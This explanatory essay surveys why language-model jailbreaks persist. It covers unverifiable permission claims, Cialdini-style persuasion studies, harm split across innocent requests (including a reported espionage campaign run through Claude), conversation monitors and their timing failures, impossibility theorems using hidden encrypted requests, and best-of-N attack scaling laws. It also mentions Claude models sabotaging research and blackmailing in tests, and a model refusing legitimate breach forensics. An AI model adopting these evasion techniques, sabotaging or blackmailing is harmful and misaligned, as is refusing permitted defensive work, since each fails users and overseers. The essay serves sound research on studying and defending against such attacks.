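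Mismatched generalisation now occurs in new areas. One is tool use, which Claude 4's safety training had hardly covered. Another may be the AI's name. Claude Sonnet 4 was much more likely to sabotage research when Kutasov and colleagues gave the AI in a test scenario a name other than Claude. Developers can fill such gaps with better data as they find them, and in principle could continue until few are left.

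That would not be enough, because a model can interpret a request correctly, in a format its training covered well, and still give harmful help. It may have relied on a false assumption about the user or received only a harmless part of the plan.

### Claims a model cannot check

A language model's reply depends on the text it receives. If a homeowner and a burglar send the same message x about the same lock, the model gives any reply y the same probability π(y|x) for both, however good its judgement is. A claim to own the house helps the model tell them apart only if homeowners are more likely than burglars to make it.

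Suppose that one in a hundred people asking a model about a lock is a burglar, and that half of the honest ones mention that the house is theirs. If only a tenth of burglars say so, a user who makes the claim has a 0.2% chance of being a burglar, down from 1%. Once burglars learn that the claim works, all of them make it, and the chance rises to 2%. Anyone can type the sentence, so if a model relies on it, attackers will learn to use it.

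Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, collected prompt logs that attackers had accidentally left exposed while using coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026) found that a plain statement of permission was enough to get the models to comply most of the time, and that the logs contained no sophisticated encoding or trickery. Some attackers claimed to own the equipment they were targeting, and others described the work as a hacking competition or a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find its security weaknesses. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) adds that the models were mostly closed ones, whose developers control the safeguards.

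In one log, a single claim changed a model's assessment. An attacker was sending an "account update" email to tens of millions of addresses to find out which still worked. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up for the service and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". The attacker then said the addresses belonged to the service's own former users. The model accepted this, said the subject lines were accurate and gave an innocent explanation for why the address datasets had names that referred to other companies. Cisco Talos found that the domain had a history of harvesting people's contacts without consent.

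Models sometimes resisted. One asked a would-be tester for the address of a bug bounty programme or a written agreement before it would probe a company's systems. Another balked at helping someone who controlled nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions, but only after it had built the basic tool for flooding websites with traffic. Cisco Talos does not report how often models refused, and its logs come from people who carelessly exposed their work, who are not a random sample of attackers. The logs are therefore good evidence that simple claims have worked in real operations, but only weak evidence of how often.

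A model that treated everyone as dishonest would fail honest users instead. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was breached, and its main cloud model refused to analyse the forensic data. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* calls this kind of problem a "safety penalty". Defenders and attackers ask for much the same work, and often differ only in whether they have permission, which the model can't detect.

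### Persuasion

Some appeals raise compliance without giving the model any good reason to comply. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) tested seven principles of human persuasion described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a member of the team. The researchers asked three reasoning models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, how to make six substances, all regulated drugs or their ingredients. Each persuasive prompt had a control of similar length and tone. The team ran 500 conversations for every combination, 126,000 in total.

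| Principle | What the persuasive version added | Compliance, control | Compliance, persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The model had already answered a milder request | 47% | 83% |
| Unity | A relative was asking | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | Other people commonly did the same | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | A famous expert was asking | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity | Time was running out | 54% | 63% |
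| Liking | Praise for the model | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | The user had done the model a favour | 24% | 31% |

Overall, compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. It rose for every principle in every model, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. The team deliberately chose substances that the models neither always refused nor always explained how to make. Persuasion can make the most difference on such requests, so these rates don't show how often the models help with drug synthesis in general. Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles, since the results depended heavily on how they had worded each one.

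Praise is the clearest case in the table because a compliment has no bearing on whether anyone should have the instructions, whereas a claim about who is asking would matter if it were true. The researchers tentatively suggest that models learn social patterns from human text, in which people defer to experts and return favours, and that training on human ratings then rewards agreeable replies. If so, persuasion is partly a form of competing objectives. Commitment had the largest effect, which may be due as much to text continuation as to social patterns, because a conversation that already contains one full answer makes another more likely.

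An earlier study by the same group used GPT-4o mini, an older model that does not reason before replying, and found that compliance rose from 33.4% to 72.1%. The group attributes the smaller rise in the newer study to the newer models and to harder requests, since the earlier study had also asked for insults. But the figures Schneier quotes in *GPT-4o-mini Falls for Psychological Manipulation* make the second reason doubtful. Compliance rose by 39 percentage points for insults and 38 for a drug request, so the type of request made little difference there. Reasoning probably helps, and the newer models sometimes noted in their reasoning that the user was flattering them, but their compliance still rose.

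### Harm split across innocent requests

Everything so far assumes that some message contains a harmful request, however well disguised. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, pointed out that none has to. Write the harmful result as

w = S(e₁, e₂, … eₙ),

where each e is a piece that the model may properly provide and S is the plan for putting the pieces together. Their example is ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Several of its components are ordinary functions that any programmer might want. The attacker requests each in a separate conversation and assembles them afterwards. A filter checks whether each e is acceptable, correctly finds that it is, and never sees S.

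Glukhov and colleagues note that Isaac Asimov found the same loophole in his fictional laws of robotics. In his story, several robots each do something that seems innocent, and their combined actions poison a person.

In principle, an attacker could extract a forbidden text even from a model limited to two permitted replies, by instructing it to spell out the text one bit per reply. At eight bits per character, a thousand characters would take 8,000 questions. This extreme case requires the model to follow the instructions reliably and any input filter to let them through.

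A more important limit in the ordinary case is that an attacker who splits up a request must already know the plan. Even if the model supplies every piece, the attacker has to know which pieces to ask for and how to combine them. Splitting is therefore most useful when the pieces are hard to make and the plan is easy to find, and much less useful when the plan is the secret. So a filter that checks each reply separately may protect some kinds of dangerous knowledge quite well and others not at all.

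*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes an attack in which one model splits a task into harmless-looking questions, puts them to the target model, and reasons from the collected answers. Better refusal training doesn't address this, because the attacker never has to trick the target. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a later benchmark, tests software agents against this kind of attack. Its 101 starting tasks were written by hand on the principle that no part should be harmful by itself.

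Attackers had by then used the method in a real operation. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign, detected that September, against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

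The attackers falsely told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software held the overall plan and gave separate copies of Claude small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. Each job looked legitimate by itself. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, at up to several operations per second, while people approved the main steps. It also made things up, including passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

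Sustained activity revealed the campaign. Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them over the next ten days and improved its classifiers. The published report includes none of the attackers' prompts, so outsiders can't judge how innocent each job looked.

In a similar case in the Talos logs, a toolkit named Hephaestus divided break-ins among more than a dozen specialised agents, none of which had the full objective, and its operators described the work in neutral words. Cisco Talos found successful break-ins, mainly in Southeast Asia, and little or no sign that the models had resisted.

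### Training on disguised requests

If a model fails on disguised harmful requests, a developer can add such requests to its training. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, used the model's own replies to choose which ones to add. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct reply 64 times to each of 5,000 harmful requests framed as role-play or hypotheticals, and three other models voted on whether each reply was harmful. For 2,388 of the requests, the model gave both harmful and safe replies, so one of its safe replies could be the training example.

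They then trained the model on half of these requests, either the half it failed most often or a random half. In some versions they alternated the requests with an equal number of harmless ones disguised in the same ways. The last column of the table is discriminability, d′, calculated from the first two columns by counting every safe reply to a harmful request as a refusal.

| Training | Disguised harmful requests answered harmfully | Disguised harmless requests refused | Plain harmless requests refused | d′ |
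|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% | 1.96 |
| Hardest half only | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% | 1.05 |
| Hardest half with look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% | 1.66 |
| Random half with look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% | 1.94 |

Without harmless look-alikes in its training, the model learned to refuse almost any disguised request, much as Claude v1.3 had with role-play. Adding look-alikes reversed much of this over-refusal and kept some of the gain in safety. But no version was better than the original at telling harmful disguised requests from harmless ones, and the training had mostly made the model more likely to refuse. A smaller model with three billion weights became worse at telling them apart. Its d′, a measure of this ability, fell from 1.9 to about 1.4 even with look-alikes.

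Gupta and colleagues tested only these two small models, and a larger one might learn the distinction from the same data. Their results still suggest that anyone who reports a fall in attack success should also report refusals of harmless requests in the same disguise. Every trained version in the table also refused at least three times as many undisguised harmless questions as the original model.

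### Teaching the reasons

A set of examples can be consistent with several rules. A model trained on a hundred refusals to help burglars could learn not to help people break in, or it could learn to avoid the subject of locks. Anthropic has proposed a method called model spec midtraining to address this. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, the model trains on synthetic documents that explain its rules and the reasons for them. This should help it learn the intended rules from the fine-tuning examples.

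In Anthropic's tests with simulated dilemmas, training on reasons worked much better than training on examples alone. Training on examples that closely resembled the test reduced bad behaviour on that test but not on separate, broader ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such examples, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not. The more successful data consisted of conversations in which the model gave advice, with each reply finally rewritten by Claude to fit its constitution. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting, the rate of bad behaviour was 19% instead of about 1%.

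These were not jailbreak tests, but a model that has learned why a rule exists could plausibly recognise a violation in an unfamiliar disguise, which would help with mismatched generalisation. Kutasov and colleagues think that training directly against a specific, known jailbreak is sensible. Neither method lets the model verify who is typing, so a model that understands why it shouldn't help burglars may still believe a burglar who claims to be locked out.

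For that reason Glukhov and colleagues argued that developers should treat misuse as a security problem instead of trying to judge text ever more accurately. Developers can use access controls to decide which users to trust from information outside the conversation, so that the decision doesn't depend on how convincing a prompt sounds. They can then monitor those users for misuse. Anthropic has taken a step in this direction by having organisations apply for its less restricted model.

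### Judging whole conversations

If each message looks innocent on its own, a monitor has to read more than one to detect the harm. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compared 17 kinds of monitor on about 6,200 transcripts of software agents, some harmful and some not. In one part of the set, a user had divided a harmful goal into between three and thirteen requests. In another, the harmful instruction arrived through a tool, as in prompt injection. The monitors differed in how much they read and what they judged.

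The main measure was the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful transcript higher than a random harmless one. Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached 0.95 on divided requests and 0.99 on prompt injection. Monitors that judged the content of incoming messages reached only 0.52 on prompt injection, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Monitoring the agent's actions makes sense because the harm happens there, whoever asked for it.

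The monitors' timing was much worse. In one transcript, the agent commits at message 25 to sending a phishing email and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 1 would interrupt a user who had done nothing wrong, and one at message 71 would come too late. Pramod and colleagues therefore credited a monitor only if its first alarm came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal. By that standard, every monitor did poorly on divided requests.

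The monitors were allowed to raise false alarms on up to 10% of harmless conversations. At that limit, if one conversation in a thousand were harmful, even a monitor that caught every harmful one would raise about a hundred false alarms for each real case. The transcripts are tidier than those from real use because a single language model wrote both the agent's turns and the tools' replies.

A monitor can assess only what it receives, and an attacker can put each request in a new conversation. The developer then has to link conversations from the same account, but attackers can open more accounts or use several companies' models. They can also switch to an uncensored model. One attacker in the Talos logs did this after spending a long time trying to get a restricted model to probe apps for weaknesses, and the uncensored model did the work quickly.

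## Whether some prompt must always succeed

The jailbreaks described so far exploited particular gaps, such as a format that safety-tuning missed or a claim that the model couldn't check. Several groups have tried to determine mathematically whether other gaps must remain even after a developer closes every known one. How much their theorems prove depends on what they assume about language models.

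### A good part and a bad part

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, begin by splitting a model in two. Its training text came from many sources, some toxic and some polite, and we can think of its output as a blend of them. If we put the badly behaved sources in one group and the rest in another, the probability that the model gives to a text s is

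P(s) = α P₋(s) + (1−α) P₊(s).

Here P₋ is the ill-behaved part, P₊ is the well-behaved part, and α is the weight of P₋ before the model reads anything. Safety-tuning can make α tiny but not zero, just as it makes harmful replies rarer but never impossible.

A prompt changes these weights in the way that evidence changes beliefs in Bayes' rule. After the model has read a prompt s, the odds of the bad part against the good part are

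[α/(1−α)] · [P₋(s)/P₊(s)].

If the bad part, P₋, is fifty times as likely as the good part, P₊, to produce a sentence, including that sentence in the prompt multiplies the odds of the bad part relative to the good part by fifty. The attacker therefore looks for text that is likely under P₋ but very unlikely under P₊.

This works faster when the two parts are easier to tell apart, which Wolf and colleagues measure with a number β. (This is not the β that sets the KL penalty in training.) When P₋ is writing, the KL divergence between the two parts' predictions for the next sentence averages at least β. Each sentence from the bad part therefore adds at least β, on average, to the logarithm of the odds, which multiplies the odds by about e^β.

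Wolf and colleagues also score every sentence from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good, and assume that the bad part's average score never rises above some negative number γ. Their Theorem 1 guarantees a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, with a length of

(1/β) · (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) sentences.

If ln(1/α) = 20, the bad part starts with a weight of about two in a billion. With β = 10 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives (20 + 4.6 + 1.4)/10, or about 2.6 sentences. Each sentence multiplies the odds in favour of the bad part by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the odds rise from e⁻²⁰ to e⁻¹⁰ after one sentence, are even after two and reach about 22,000 to one after three. If the developer made the bad part a million times rarer, ln(1/α) would grow by 13.8 and the attacker would need only about 1.4 more sentences.

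### Protective prompts and long conversations

A protective system prompt acts as evidence for the good part. Theorem 2 covers a system prompt of L sentences drawn from P₊ and adds roughly

(β′/β) · L + (σ/β) · √(L/δ) + 1

sentences to the guaranteed length of the attack, with probability 1−δ. Here β′ is an upper limit on the same divergence for which β is the lower limit, and σ describes how much the evidence varies from one sentence to the next. The first term usually dominates, so the delay grows in proportion to the length of the system prompt. Twice as many protective sentences buy about twice the delay, and no finite number of them gives complete protection.

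The model's own replies can protect it too. If a user asks for something racist and the model declines, the refusal becomes part of the text it reads next and shifts it towards its good part. Wolf and colleagues prove that an attacker in a conversation may have to supply extra text roughly in proportion to everything the model has said. Generating many replies and keeping the best-behaved one helps much less. Choosing the best of n adds (ln n)/β sentences to the prompt an attacker needs, so when β is 10, choosing from 1,000 replies adds about 0.7 of a sentence.

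To see whether real models behave like this, Wolf and colleagues measured Llama 2 13B chat, an open model from 2023, on traits such as being disagreeable. They estimated β at about 20, β′ at about 30 and σ² at about 50. With those values and δ at 0.1, a system prompt of ten sentences would add about 20 sentences to the guaranteed length. In practice, about three sentences made the model show the unwanted trait, and a default protective prompt delayed this by about one sentence. These shorter attacks are consistent with the theorem, which only gives a length that is sufficient.

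They also found that β was about five times smaller for the pretrained model than for the safety-tuned one. This suggests that safety-tuning makes bad behaviour rarer, which lengthens the attack needed, but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour, which shortens it. Wolf and colleagues leave this as a conjecture. Suppose that training raises both ln(1/α) and β from 4 to 20. The bad part's starting weight falls from about 2% to two in a billion, but ln(1/α)/β is still 1, so an attacker needs about as many sentences as before to make the odds even.

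### What the mixture theorem assumes

The most demanding assumption is that the bad part stays bad after any prompt. A small chance of bad behaviour is not enough by itself to guarantee a successful prompt. For example, if a model writes one harmful sentence in every thousand, at random, whatever it has read, no prompt can raise the chance of a harmful sentence above 0.1%. Theorem 1 doesn't apply to this model because it has no persistently bad part. The probability that it writes n harmful sentences in a row is 0.001ⁿ, which shrinks too fast for any fixed α to describe.

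Real language models are probably closer to the mixture than to this random model, because they tend to continue in the manner of the text so far, as Meincke and colleagues' commitment results suggest. But the theorem is a worse fit for models that have learned to recover from harmful openings, like the one Qi and colleagues trained.

Theorem 1 guarantees that a successful prompt exists, but doesn't make it easy to find. In the proof, the prompt's sentences come from P₋, which nobody knows how to extract from a real model. If someone could, finding a prompt would be easy, because Wolf and colleagues prove that most sufficiently long prompts drawn from P₋ succeed. With the Llama values of β and σ, and the α and ε of the earlier example, at least 90% of those longer than five sentences would work.

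The researchers used a copy of Llama they had fine-tuned to misbehave in place of P₋, and the chat model itself in place of P₊. The attack still worked, which is good evidence for the mechanism. It is weaker evidence about ordinary attackers, because making the misbehaving copy required the ability to train the model, and anyone who can do that can remove its refusals directly.

The theorem has two further limits that matter for dangerous capabilities. It covers only the next sentence, and a disagreeable sentence is much easier to produce than pages of accurate instructions. (Scoring whole paragraphs would fix this in principle, with different values of α and β.) The theorem also describes a model by itself, without a classifier or a limit on message length. Wolf and colleagues note that a length limit could in theory protect a well-aligned model, since better alignment makes the required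 prompt longer.

### How small the safe region is

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as opening a neighbour's lock, and a query, which is the wording around it. The attacker may change only the query. Each concept has a set of possible explanations, some harmful and some safe, and the model assigns each a probability in response to the prompt. They count the model as jailbroken if the harmful explanations have a total probability of at least p. The threshold p can be small, because someone who keeps asking will need only about 1/p tries to get a harmful one.

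They make two main assumptions. One is that safety-tuning leaves the harmful explanations possible, and the other is that an attacker can shift the model's probabilities towards harm by up to a distance ε by changing the query. The chance that a jailbreak exists is then at least

1 − γₛ · [1 − Φ(a + ε√(n−1))],

where n is the number of explanations and Φ(z) is the share of the standard bell curve below z. If h of the explanations are harmful, a is roughly

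(h − 1 − (n−1)p) / √((n−1)p(1−p)).

The number γₛ describes how densely safety-tuning packs models into the region the attacker can't reach, compared with an even spread over all possible responses. The probability is over the models that training might have produced.

Suppose there are 1,001 explanations, 20 of them harmful, and p is 1%. Then a is about 2.9, and only about 0.2% of the ways of spreading probability over the explanations are safe. If the attacker can also shift the probabilities by 0.05, only about five in a million stay safe. The safe region is small because a harmful explanation can take many forms, and Su and colleagues doubt that developers could write enough safe replies to outnumber them.

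However, safety-tuning does not choose a response at random. In this example, if γₛ is above about 220,000, the lower bound falls to zero and the theorem no longer guarantees anything. Su and colleagues title the theorem "Jailbreak is unavoidable", but that is true only if training has not concentrated the model strongly enough in the safe region. The framework also assumes the attacker's power to shift the probabilities rather than proving it, and doesn't cover conversations of several turns.

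Su and colleagues argue that the KL penalty keeps harmful replies possible, so they changed what it compares. For harmful requests, the penalty now keeps the new model close to what the starting model would write if the prompt included a reminder to be safe. With DPO, this cut the average attack success rate from 42.0% to 37.0% on one set of requests and from 28.4% to 20.9% on another, so most of the attacks that worked before still worked. A score for general helpfulness fell slightly, from 6.8 to 6.6.

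### Filters that are faster than the model

Both theorems leave open whether a separate filter could catch the harmful prompts. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. They argue that a filter as powerful as the model would make the model unnecessary, and that someone would then have to align the filter.

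The proof relies on hiding a harmful request inside innocent text. Suppose one person writes harmless messages and tosses a coin whenever two wordings would do equally well. A second person does the same, but uses the bits of an encrypted harmful request instead of coin tosses. If the encrypted request looks random, nobody can tell the two people's messages apart without decrypting them. Ball and colleagues construct a model that recovers the choices from the wording, decrypts the hidden request and carries it out.

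To stop a filter from decrypting it as well, the sender uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but takes a set amount of computation to solve. The solver starts with a number r, squares it t times in a row and keeps only the remainder after dividing by n, where n is the product of two primes. The result is

r^(2ᵗ) mod n.

Someone who knows the two primes can take a shortcut. Let n = 3 × 11 = 33, r = 2 and t = 10. A solver who doesn't know the primes has to square ten times. The sender multiplies (3−1) by (11−1) to get 20, finds that 2¹⁰ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 20, and calculates 2⁴ to get the answer, 16. With very large primes, the sender can choose t so that the language model has time to finish the squaring but the filter doesn't.

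Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this model may be contrived, since it decodes secret messages in its users' wording and obeys them, but they reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real ones, such as a flaw in Ethereum contracts that thieves used in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. Still, the theorem rules out only a filtering method that works for every possible model. A developer needs a filter for only one model, and ordinary training gives that model no obvious reason to learn such a code, though a saboteur might put one in deliberately. Base64 was a milder, more natural example of such a code.

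Ball and colleagues prove similar results for filters that read the model's replies, even if the filter has more computing power than the model. Their proof assumes that a reply is harmful because it hides a message that only a very long computation can reveal. That assumption is reasonable for a model passing secrets, but a burglar has to be able to read the instructions a model gives him, and a filter can read them too. Ball and colleagues agree that filtering replies is easy wherever harm is easy to recognise. A further theorem covers filters that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them, and it depends on watermarks that survive the rewriting.

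### Whether the cryptography still holds

The main theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, and its proof relies on repeated squaring having no shortcut unless you know the primes. A fast method of factoring large numbers or a large quantum computer would provide a shortcut.

This assumption became less certain in December 2026. Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with OpenAI, disclosed that their researchers had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The statement doesn't name the affected schemes, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that the companies will not publish their methods. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the weaknesses extend to repeated squaring.

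Other researchers have built time-lock puzzles on a different problem, learning with errors, which involves solving linear equations that contain small random errors. Cryptographers think this problem may resist quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI state that their findings do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, the best known of which rest on closely related problems. The attacks in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) target the HAWK signature scheme and a weakened version of the AES cipher, and the theorem uses neither. So the theorem probably still holds in some form, although its detailed proof uses repeated squaring.

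Ball and colleagues also prove versions in which the model cooperates with the attacker. If the two share a secret key, the result needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and it holds even against filters that are slower than the model. If they share a long enough random key and hide only one request, the result needs no unproven assumption, because encryption with a random key used once is unbreakable. If the model instead publishes a key that anyone can use, the proof requires public-key encryption. A break in one scheme would invalidate the proof for ordinary prompts but would not show that filters work.

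### Asking again

An attacker may not need a clever prompt at all. Language models choose their tokens partly at random, so the same request can produce a refusal one time and an answer the next. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in N tries is

1 − (1−p)^N.

If the probability p of a forbidden answer is 0.001 on each try, the chance of getting at least one is about 10% after 100 tries, 63% after 1,000 and more than 99% after 5,000. This model would almost certainly pass a safety test with only one try per question.

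But the average grows much more slowly because requests differ in difficulty. The table compares two imaginary sets of requests with nearly the same average success rate on a single try. In one set, every request has a p of 0.5%. In the other, p is 1% for half of the requests and 0.001% for the rest.

| Tries per request | Requests answered, equal difficulty | Requests answered, unequal difficulty |
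|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 39% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 55% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 82% |

In the unequal set, the easy half falls quickly and the attacker then spends nearly all the remaining tries on the hard half.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, used this to explain a puzzling result. In December 2024 John Hughes and colleagues had found that average attack success on 159 harmful requests followed a power law. For large N, the share of requests still unanswered after N attempts falls in proportion to N^(−b), for some constant b. But for any single request, if each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1−p)^N, which falls exponentially and therefore much faster.

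Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average follows a power law when the density of p across requests is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same behaviour for problems in general. The chance that any one request keeps failing still falls exponentially with the number of tries, but harder requests always remain. The theory also explains an exception in the data of Hughes and colleagues, Llama 3 8B, which failed faster than any power law. It had no very hard requests, since every one succeeded within the number of tries allowed.

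### The dispute over how fast risk grows

The shape of the curve matters because developers can't practically try every request a million times, so they have to extrapolate from small tests. Suppose that 10% of requests are still unanswered after 100 tries. If b stays at 0.5, 1% will be unanswered after 10,000 tries, but if b is 2, only 0.001% will be.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the values of p follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests still unanswered then follows a power law with a fixed exponent b, so extrapolating from n tries to N means multiplying that share by (n/N)^b. If an attack has succeeded on 60% of requests after 100 tries and b is 0.3, the remaining 40% falls to about 20% after 1,000 tries.

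Tests of the rule used three attacks, two models and two automated judges. From 100 tries per request, the rule predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method puts each request's observed success rate, p, into 1 − (1−p)^N, where N is the number of tries, and its average error was 12.04 points. This method underestimates the risk because a request that never succeeded in 100 tries gets a p of zero, so its predicted success rate stays at zero however many tries are made. In one case, the true rate was 75.2%, the simpler method predicted 63.4%, and the new rule predicted 74.3%.

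Feng and colleagues also found that one attack could be less successful than another on a single try but overtake it by the fifteenth. Ranking attacks or models on one try per request can therefore give the wrong order when an attacker keeps trying.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that a strong enough attack changes the form of the curve. In their formula, the share still unanswered after N tries is proportional to

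N^(−ν) · e^(−μN),

where μ depends on the safest requests. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, μ is zero and a power law remains. If even the safest one has some minimum risk on each try, μ is positive and the exponential eventually takes over. With a minimum risk of 0.1%, μ is about 0.001. The exponential factor is then about 0.37 after 1,000 tries and 0.00005 after 10,000. In their experiments, a small Llama model under attack showed the faster decline, and a stronger GPT model stayed close to a power law.

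Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both accounts. Using up to 10,000 tries on each of 400 requests, Biroli found that the exponent rises steadily, from about 0.1 at two tries to above 2 after hundreds. Biroli proposes that the logarithm of p follows a bell curve. Extremely hard requests would then be rarer than a power law requires, so an attacker would run out of them sooner. When Biroli fitted this model to 100 tries and extrapolated to 10,000, its estimates of the share of requests still unanswered were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 to 2 for the Beta model.

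Biroli attributes the exponential decline to the size of the test set. Any finite list has a hardest request, and once the attacker has succeeded on all the others, the curve follows that one request and falls exponentially. By this explanation, the exponential decline should begin later with a longer list, and it did when Biroli compared random subsets of different sizes. Halder and colleagues could still be right that strong attacks leave no request nearly safe, since a finite list would produce an exponential decline whether or not they are.

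The fixed exponent seems good enough for going from 100 tries to 1,000, and on one of Biroli's models it was as accurate as the newer method up to about 300. For larger steps, the drifting exponent has better support, but the evidence comes mainly from open models with three to nine billion weights and from an attack that requires access to them. None of these curves supports a precise forecast for a leading commercial model.

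Errors by automated judges add up over repeated tries as well. If a judge wrongly marks one harmless reply in a thousand as harmful, after 1,000 tries 63% of requests will appear jailbroken even if none is. When people checked a sample of replies from one of Biroli's models, they agreed with only 14% of one judge's "harmful" labels and 79% of another's. Biroli repeated the analysis with stricter labels and found the same pattern, but the absolute success rates changed a lot.

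All these formulas assume that nothing happens to the attacker between tries. Suppose each try has a 0.1% chance of success and each failure has a 1% chance of getting the account banned. An attacker with one account then has only about a 9% chance of succeeding before the ban, whereas success would be almost certain with unlimited tries. With ten accounts, the chance rises to about 61%. Someone who runs their own copy of the model can keep trying for as long as they like.

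## How restrictions on current models hold up

A proof that some prompt will get past a prohibition does not establish how long an attacker would need to find it. In May 2024, attackers needed hardly any time. Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that simple attacks got leading models to answer 98% to 100% of its harmful questions.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. For each system, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would get questions about biological misuse answered. Finding one for the first system took ten minutes, because an attack that was already public worked. The second system took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, because the expert had to invent a new attack. AISI attributes the increase to extra layers of protection,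 including OpenAI's deliberative alignment and Anthropic's classifiers, and to more effort by companies to find and fix universal jailbreaks.

AISI still found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. The added protection had made jailbreaks slower to find, but the answers an attacker got were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

The trend covers only two systems, and the hours of expert time an attack takes depend on who is attacking and how lucky they are. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, calls this measure "pretty rough". Davies's team at AISI carries out these attacks, and Davies expects them to grow more complex as defences improve.

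The same talk shows that the difficulty of jailbreaking varies by topic and model, which helps to explain why outsiders get such different impressions of it. The team took about five hours to break one model on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful topics. Recent models from different companies took between half an hour and five hours. A company can therefore truthfully report that its model is robust on one topic while users are posting toxic text from it on another. Even within a single topic, AISI found that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak. Biological misuse is among the best-defended topics, and AISI suggests that topics with fewer innocent uses are easier to defend because blocking them inconveniences honest users less.

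There is little sign that models become robust simply by becoming more capable, though some researchers had hoped that a clever enough model would recognise attempts to trick it. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with how well they withstood attacks from a public competition. A straight-line fit between the two accounted for only 9.7% of the variation (R² = 0.097). Even this weak link needn't mean that capability itself helps, because companies that build capable models may also spend more on defending them. Davies attributes most of the improvement in robustness to deliberate investment.

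### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, estimated models' resistance to jailbreaks in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, such as role-play framings, encodings and fabricated earlier turns of a conversation. The team drew 1,000 attacks at random from more than 100 million possible combinations, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks a system to find its weaknesses) put together another 500.

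They tried the attacks on requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If it succeeded on at least half, they tried it on 24 more, and if it passed that round, they tried it on the domain's full set of 72. They counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set in at least one domain.

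| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

More than three quarters of the expert's attacks were universal against Grok 4.5, although the expert hadn't designed them for any particular model. They mostly succeeded against the same models and in the same domains as the random attacks, but far more often. The expert's experience seems to have helped in exploiting known weak points rather than in finding new ones.

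The dollar figure is the expected cost for an attacker who works through random candidates, gives each a cheap trial, and fully tests only the promising ones. In slightly simplified notation, it is

cost = c · [8 + s · (103 − 8)] · (1/w) · d.

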